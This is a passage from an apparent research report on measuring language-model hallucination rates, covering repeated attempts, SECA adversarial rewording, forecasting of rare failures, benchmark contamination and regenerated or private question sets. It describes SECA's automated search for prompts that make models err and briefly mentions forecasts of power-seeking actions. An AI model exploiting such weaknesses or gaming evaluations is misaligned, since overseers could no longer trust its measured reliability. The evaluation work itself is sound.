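| Model and wording | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original questions | 7% | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, rewritten questions | 29% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini, original questions | under 1% | 1% | 1% |
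| GPT-4o mini, rewritten questions | 18% | 25% | 28% |

Asking the same questions repeatedly raised Llama-3-8B's figure from 7% to 56%, but made much less difference for GPT-4o mini. If every rewritten question had the same 18% chance of failure on each try, 30 tries would have produced at least one failure on nearly all of them. The actual figure was 28%, so a minority of the rewrites failed often while most hardly ever did.

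The formula therefore can't convert an average failure rate into an elicited one without further information. An average of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers any question, or that it always fails on one question in 100 and never on the rest. After 100 tries per question, a tester would find failures on about 63% of questions in the first case and 1% in the second.

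Researchers who report an elicited rate should state the search budget, including any effort spent before the final test. In SECA, "30 tries" covers only the answers to the finished prompt. To produce that prompt, the program could generate up to nine rewrites in each of 30 rounds, or 270 per question. Attacking one model on 100 questions took 8 to 16 hours of computing on graphics processors. Researchers should also state whether the search used the model's internal probabilities, as SECA's does, since chatbot users can't see them.

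### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Before release, a developer would like to know the worst response a model will give across millions of queries. Replaying past conversations can't measure very rare errors, since OpenAI's version stops working below about one error in 200,000 messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to extrapolate from a much smaller test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

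Their method relies on the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of producing a bad answer even if it hasn't produced one yet. They estimate this chance, $p$, for each test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular bad output or by sampling many answers. Then they convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with $p$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow a simple pattern, in which the top score grows in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

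For example, suppose that, on the line, the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of a bad answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one third. The method assumes that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a 5% chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

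This requires the test queries to come from the same population as the real ones and the test to be large enough for its top scores to follow the pattern. The line depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can shift it considerably.

In tests on four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 5% would fall within it for any true value from 0.5% to 50%.

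These tests concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues also forecast power-seeking actions, but hallucination isn't among the behaviours they highlight. Such a forecast would add little for ordinary factual errors, because at the 4.8% rate that OpenAI measured for major errors in GPT-5's responses, 100 responses have a 99% chance of containing at least one. The method would suit a specific dangerous falsehood better, such as advice to take a tenfold overdose of a particular medicine. The tester would still have to decide in advance which wrong outputs to look for, and a false answer can take many forms.

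Related work tries to estimate very low probabilities directly. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and Hilton as the closest to their own work. It estimated how often a model's most likely next word would be one specific word, across prompts drawn from a synthetic distribution. A single word is a much narrower target than a false statement, which a model can phrase in many ways. Importance sampling has a similar aim and similar risks, as shown by the rare-failure estimate that was 283 times too low.

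### When the worst case reaches ordinary users

A wording that only an automated search would find doesn't harm users, but with enough users, somebody will use almost any natural wording. Suppose one prompt in a million uses a wording that always produces a false answer. This adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the hallucination rate in typical use, but a service that receives a billion prompts a day would give 1,000 more false answers daily.

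When a wrong answer could cause serious harm, even a low error rate can deserve attention. If 10,000 people ask for the maximum dose of a medicine and one wording in 100 leads to a dangerous answer, about 100 of them could receive it. A developer should find the wordings that fail and fix the model's answers to them, whatever the average error rate is, even though 1% would look excellent on a quiz.

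People can also encounter bad wordings by accident, and some are common. Simhi and colleagues found errors after realistic introductions, and users often sound confident about things that aren't true. A developer who tells a chatbot to answer briefly, perhaps to save money, applies that instruction to every user, including those who would prefer a longer answer.

The rewrites that SECA finds read naturally, but it is harder to tell whether anyone would type them. A company could check by collecting the different ways its users have asked the same question and running a new model on each. The average error rate, weighted by how many people used each wording, would estimate the typical-use rate for that question. The highest error rate among wordings used by at least, say, ten people would be a worst case that users actually encounter.

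## Question sets that are generated afresh or regularly replaced

Most of the benchmarks described so far are public. People copy their questions to other websites, developers collect those websites as training text, and chatbots with web access can find the copies during a test. The presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, or in pages it finds by search during the test, is called contamination. Contamination lowers the measured hallucination rate without making the model more accurate on other questions. Some researchers therefore generate new questions for every test, and others replace questions as the facts change.

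### How leaked answers lower the rate

Suppose a share $c$ of the questions has leaked. If a model errs on a share $e$ of the other questions and $e_L$ of the leaked ones, its measured rate is

$$(1-c)\,e + c\,e_L$$

If a model with a true error rate of 40% has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, its measured error rate will be 36%, and it will look better than a model with the same true rate that has memorised none.

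It is fair to discount correct answers that a model memorised from a copied test, even though it can now recall those facts. Each test question represents thousands of similar ones that people might ask, and memorising its answer does not teach the model the answers to the others.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that deliberately training models on test questions raised their accuracy by more than 50% in some cases and by less than 5% in others. The models handled unrelated text about as well as before, so their general performance would not have revealed the training.

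Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, but they can write new questions that closely match a public set and compare the model's scores on the two. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) does this for the part of TruthfulQA that covers common misconceptions. Four tests found no noticeable difference between the new questions and the originals, and 20 models then answered both sets. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), scores on the original questions were up to 16 points too high.

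Faulty answer keys can make the measured hallucination rate too high. Bang and colleagues examined the TruthfulQA answers from Llama 3.1 405B that one scoring method had marked wrong, and judged that more than 200, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. Such errors can make a model's TruthfulQA score too low, while leaked questions can make it too high.

Rewording published questions is an easier way to check for memorisation. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on law and ethics questions, but by only 2.1 points on history questions. Law and ethics were also among the subjects with more questions already on the web. But models often change their answers when the wording changes, even on questions they have never seen, so the full 19.8-point drop can't be attributed to memorisation.

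### Answers found during the test

A model with search access can find the answer key while looking for evidence. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked for this in three search agents from Perplexity. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets.

Perplexity's Sonar Pro retrieved a leaked copy for 52 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, about 1%, and answered all 52 correctly. Its accuracy was about 7 points lower on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if real, it lowered the agent's overall error rate by less than 0.1 points, so such leaks can't explain why search improves SimpleQA scores so much.

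Copies can also appear on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before SimpleQA's release, scores fell, which suggests that later pages had helped. But the limit relied on the dates attached to web pages, which are often missing. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found search engines' date filters too weak for credible tests of this sort and recommended using saved copies of the web from a fixed date.

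Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used six sets of medical questions to look for leaked benchmark material anywhere on the web. They distinguished between searches that return links to benchmark material, pages that contain a question without its answer, and pages that contain both. Only pages with both consistently helped Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, the agent they mainly studied.

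MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, had leaked the most. The agent found 507 of the 2,089 questions (24%) together with their answers. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks lowered the agent's error rate from about 15% to 13%.

Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation in accuracy at 4 points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which no link to benchmark material appeared (20.8%). But the agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149, and those three could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions.

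A high leakage rate also doesn't necessarily raise accuracy much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions. Yet its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without. An agent that searched mostly curated medical sources had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on a test built from PubMed, a database of medical research.

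### New questions from old pages

Bang and colleagues designed HalluLens so that testers can regenerate its questions. Its short-answer test works as follows:

1. Start from 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality. Sort them into ten bands by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, since central pages tend to cover better-known subjects.
2. Pick 500 pages at random from each band, and one section at random from each page.
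3. Have Llama 3.1 70B write a question that the section answers fully, without any other context.
4. Have the same model answer the question from the section, as a separate task. If the section doesn't contain the answer, write a new question. Discard questions whose answers run past ten words.
5. Put the 5,000 questions to the models being tested, without showing them the section.

The test deliberately uses old facts because it measures whether a model can recall what it probably read in training. Regenerating the questions protects against models memorising them, but a correct answer should still count if the model remembers it from the source page.

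Scores hardly changed between versions. Over three runs, the standard deviation averaged 1.01 points for the share of attempted answers that were wrong and 0.56 points for the share of all questions answered correctly. By the usual formula, drawing 5,000 different questions each time would produce about 0.9 and 0.6 points by chance alone, so regeneration added almost no further noise.

This is good evidence that versions are equally hard when they come from the same generator and the same copy of Wikipedia, in this case one from September 2023. It doesn't show that a version built two years later with a newer generator would be as hard.

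Machine-generated questions also contain errors. People checked 250 of the generated answers against the source text and found 97.2% correct, an error rate close to the 3% estimated for SimpleQA. Llama 3.1 70B also graded the tested models' answers, with about 96% accuracy, so a difference of a point or two between very good models would mean little.

The model used to generate questions can also affect the results. In the HalluLens test of nonexistent things, Mistral Nemo was least likely to hallucinate about names it had generated itself. Bang and colleagues combined three generators to reduce this kind of advantage. When they replaced one of the three with another, the order of the three models they compared stayed the same, which is reassuring but only weak evidence.

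### Questions about recent events

Another way to keep questions unseen is to ask about events after a model's training data ends. Bang and colleagues describe FreshQA as a set of 600 hand-picked questions, grouped by how often their answers change. Its maintainers update it weekly, correcting answers and moving questions between groups.

If the answer to a question has changed since it leaked into training data, a model that memorised the old answer will now be wrong, so contamination can raise the measured error rate. Leaked questions whose answers never change can still lower the error rate, as contamination usually does.

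FreshQA also mixes two kinds of error, outdated answers (such as last year's office-holder) and invented ones (such as somebody who never held the office). A tester can separate them by keeping the old answers and checking whether a wrong reply used to be right. Web search should fix most of the outdated answers but may prevent fewer of the invented ones.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a harder test for models that search. Its 335 human-written questions each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the set was built. The subjects come from continually updated records of films, video games, sports, earthquakes, software flaws and news, excluding major world events.

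LiveBrowseComp and the older BrowseComp both test difficult web research. Without search, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, but no model exceeded 2% on LiveBrowseComp. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

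Human searchers needed about the same effort on both sets, so the loss of memorised knowledge is a more likely explanation than harder new questions. This isn't conclusive, because a person may easily browse an obscure sports database that is awkward for a search tool.

A fall in accuracy on newer questions is weak evidence of contamination by itself. *Test of Time*, by Zhang, Dev and colleagues, drew two kinds of question from the same materials, some written by a language model and others made by blanking out words in the text. The two kinds showed very different patterns before and after the models' training cut-offs, so the way questions are written can create or hide a fall.

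### Whether new claims are really new

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that a claim published after a model's training ended must be new to it. The researchers collected 901 claims that fact-checkers examined in the last three months of 2025 and compared them with 491 claims from 2020 or earlier. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then measured how closely the evidence in each fact-check matched the evidence human fact-checkers had used.

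The match was weaker on the new claims for every model, so newer dates reduced contamination. But 17.1% to 29.3% of the new claims, depending on the model, still exceeded the threshold for potential contamination on all three similarity measures.

Some of these claims concerned old facts. One was that Ronald Reagan signed a law on emergency medical care in 1986. Others were new, but a model could assess them by combining things it already knew. For the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, the models could use his birth year and the minimum age for senators. (Strictly, his age makes him ineligible, but doesn't prove that he announced nothing.)

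He and colleagues call a claim contaminated if the model already knows enough of the evidence, even if neither the claim nor its verdict has leaked. This definition suits their purpose of testing how well systems find and use new evidence. It is much less suitable for estimating the hallucination rate in typical use, because people often ask chatbots about old laws and benefit when the model remembers them.

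The method for detecting contamination is also approximate. The two similarity measures based on meaning agreed with human judgements on 76% and 82% of a sample of claims. Two of the six models, including the one with the highest share of flagged claims, have unknown training cut-offs, so some claims may not have been new to them.

The six models were 5 to 11 points more accurate on the flagged claims than on the rest, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Prior knowledge probably explains much of this, although claims about well-documented facts may also be easier to check. He and colleagues also report that a different model ranked first once they removed the flagged claims. This finding is weaker, because each model had its own set of flagged claims and the top three models were within about 0.3 points of one another on the remaining claims.

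Being strict about novelty makes a test smaller and its results less precise. When the researchers kept only claims that no measure had flagged for any model, 154 of the 901 were left. At an error rate of 40%, a test of that size has a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points.

### Documents from an invented world

A tester can avoid the novelty problem by inventing the facts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, which generates business documents about people and companies that don't exist. A program first fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property and for how much. It then writes leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from templates, using the same people throughout so that the documents agree. Finally, it takes questions and answers from the database.

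The answer key is therefore correct as long as the program works properly, and no language model is needed to write or grade anything. Some questions ask about people who appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular lease leaves out, so any specific answer is invented. In a test with 150 such questions per set, GLM-4.5 invented answers 2.1% of the time and Granite-4-Small 54.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 found 95.1% of the facts present in the documents but still invented answers to 17.3% of the questions about missing ones.

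Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings and tested four models on each. Overall accuracy varied by 1.5 points for the two best models and 6.1 for the weakest, and the models ranked in broadly the same order. In a separate check with four sets of questions about the same documents, the rate at which models invented answers varied by 0.7 to 7.3 points. The widest range, from 11.2% to 18.5%, could easily be due to chance, because a 15% rate on 150 questions has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Each model answered every question eight times, but this doesn't make up for having few questions.

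The test settings affect the measured rate far more than the invented names do. GLM-4.6 made up answers to 10.2% of questions about facts missing from the documents when those documents totalled about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to 78.6% at 200,000 tokens. A tester who generated new documents and also made them longer could mistake the effect of length for a change in the model.

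RIKER measures how well a model reads documents it is given. It can't show whether the model will misremember a real person's birthday, because it contains no real people. Roig claims that a system that fails on these documents will also fail on real ones, but that success on them doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. RIKER's protection against leaks also depends on having enough different templates and names, because with too few, a model can learn the pattern from an earlier version.

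### Keeping questions private

Wang and colleagues recommend restricting access to test questions, and some builders don't publish theirs at all. This keeps the questions out of ordinary web searches and lets builders use the same set for years, so scores from different dates are easier to compare.

Keeping questions secret is hard, however. Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload a copy. Testers also normally have to send their questions to a company to test its model, so they have to trust the company not to train on them.

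Outsiders can't check a private question set for wrong answer keys or an odd mix of subjects. SimpleQA Verified could correct SimpleQA's faults only because OpenAI had published the original set. A private set made by a company that also sells models deserves particular caution, since readers have to trust the company's choice of questions as well as its grading.

Publishing a random part of the set is a reasonable compromise. Readers can judge the quality of the questions from that part, and testers can compare each model's scores on the public and private questions. A model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them. The builder can also publish old questions after replacing them.

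### Comparing one version with the next

When the questions change, a lower error rate may come from a better model or an easier test. The most direct way to tell which is to run the same models on both versions. For example, most models' scores fell after Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, which shows that the new version was harder.

If an old model is no longer available, questions that appear in both versions, called anchor questions, can serve a similar purpose. Suppose an old model got 30% wrong on the first version and also 30% wrong on the 200 anchors in it. A new model gets 20% wrong on the second version but 30% wrong on the same anchors. The apparent 10-point improvement then probably comes from easier new questions. With 200 anchors and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin of error on the comparison is about 6 points, so a real 10-point improvement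 would probably have shown up on the anchors.

Anchor questions must stay secret, because a leaked anchor makes every later model look better. They should also resemble the rest of the set. If the anchors are mostly about geography, they can't show that the new medical questions are easier.

Generating several versions at once, as Bang and colleagues and Roig did, measures how much a score moves when only the random choice of questions changes. A later change smaller than that is not worth reporting. This method can't detect a gradual change in difficulty as builders adopt new generators or sources, so they still need old models or anchors for that.

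### A fresh sample of what users ask

None of these methods makes the questions typical of what people ask:

| Question set | How the questions stay unseen | How they differ from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| HalluLens, short answers | New questions for each test | Equal numbers from ten bands of Wikipedia pages |
| FreshQA | Weekly updates | Hand-picked, with changing facts |
| LiveBrowseComp | Facts less than 90 days old when written | Obscure; dropped if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes |
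| New claims of He and colleagues | Claims from late 2025 | Chosen by fact-checkers |
| RIKER | Invented documents | Leases, sales reports and staff evaluations only |

Regenerating HalluLens every day would keep it free of memorised questions. But its measured hallucination rate would be no closer to the rate in typical use if the most obscure tenth of its pages still had the same weight as the best-known tenth.

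To estimate hallucination rates in typical use, a refreshed test needs a new random sample of real conversations at regular intervals, perhaps every month. A chatbot company could draw the sample from its own traffic, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation. An independent group would need volunteers who share their conversations and who represent chatbot users better than the people in the existing public logs.

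The sample should include common questions, even if models have probably seen them before. A user who asks for the capital of Australia benefits when the model has read the answer many times, so removing such questions as contaminated would make the measured rate too high. The tester only needs to prevent leaks of the test itself, by keeping each month's sample private until every model has answered it and by blocking any page that reproduces it.

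Personal details are harder to handle, because blanking out names would remove many questions about people, as it did in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Human reviewers could work with the original text under strict confidentiality, but then the sample could never be published in full.

People or a grading model would have to check each month's answers against current sources. All the models should answer within a few days of one another, because the correct answer to a question about the news can change. The models also need the web access and instructions that users get. If the grader changes, the tester should regrade some old answers to keep the months comparable.

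The mix of questions will change too. During an election people ask more about candidates, and the hallucination rate could rise even if the models stay the same. Testing one unchanged model every month would reveal such shifts, if it can still search the current web. The tester could also publish the rate for each kind of question and reweight each month's results to a common mix of questions.

The cost is considerable but not prohibitive. A tester needs about 6,700 independent prompts in each month's sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% in the share of responses with a major error. Checking that many long answers by hand would be expensive, so a grading model would have to do most of the checking, with people reviewing a random sample of its grades.
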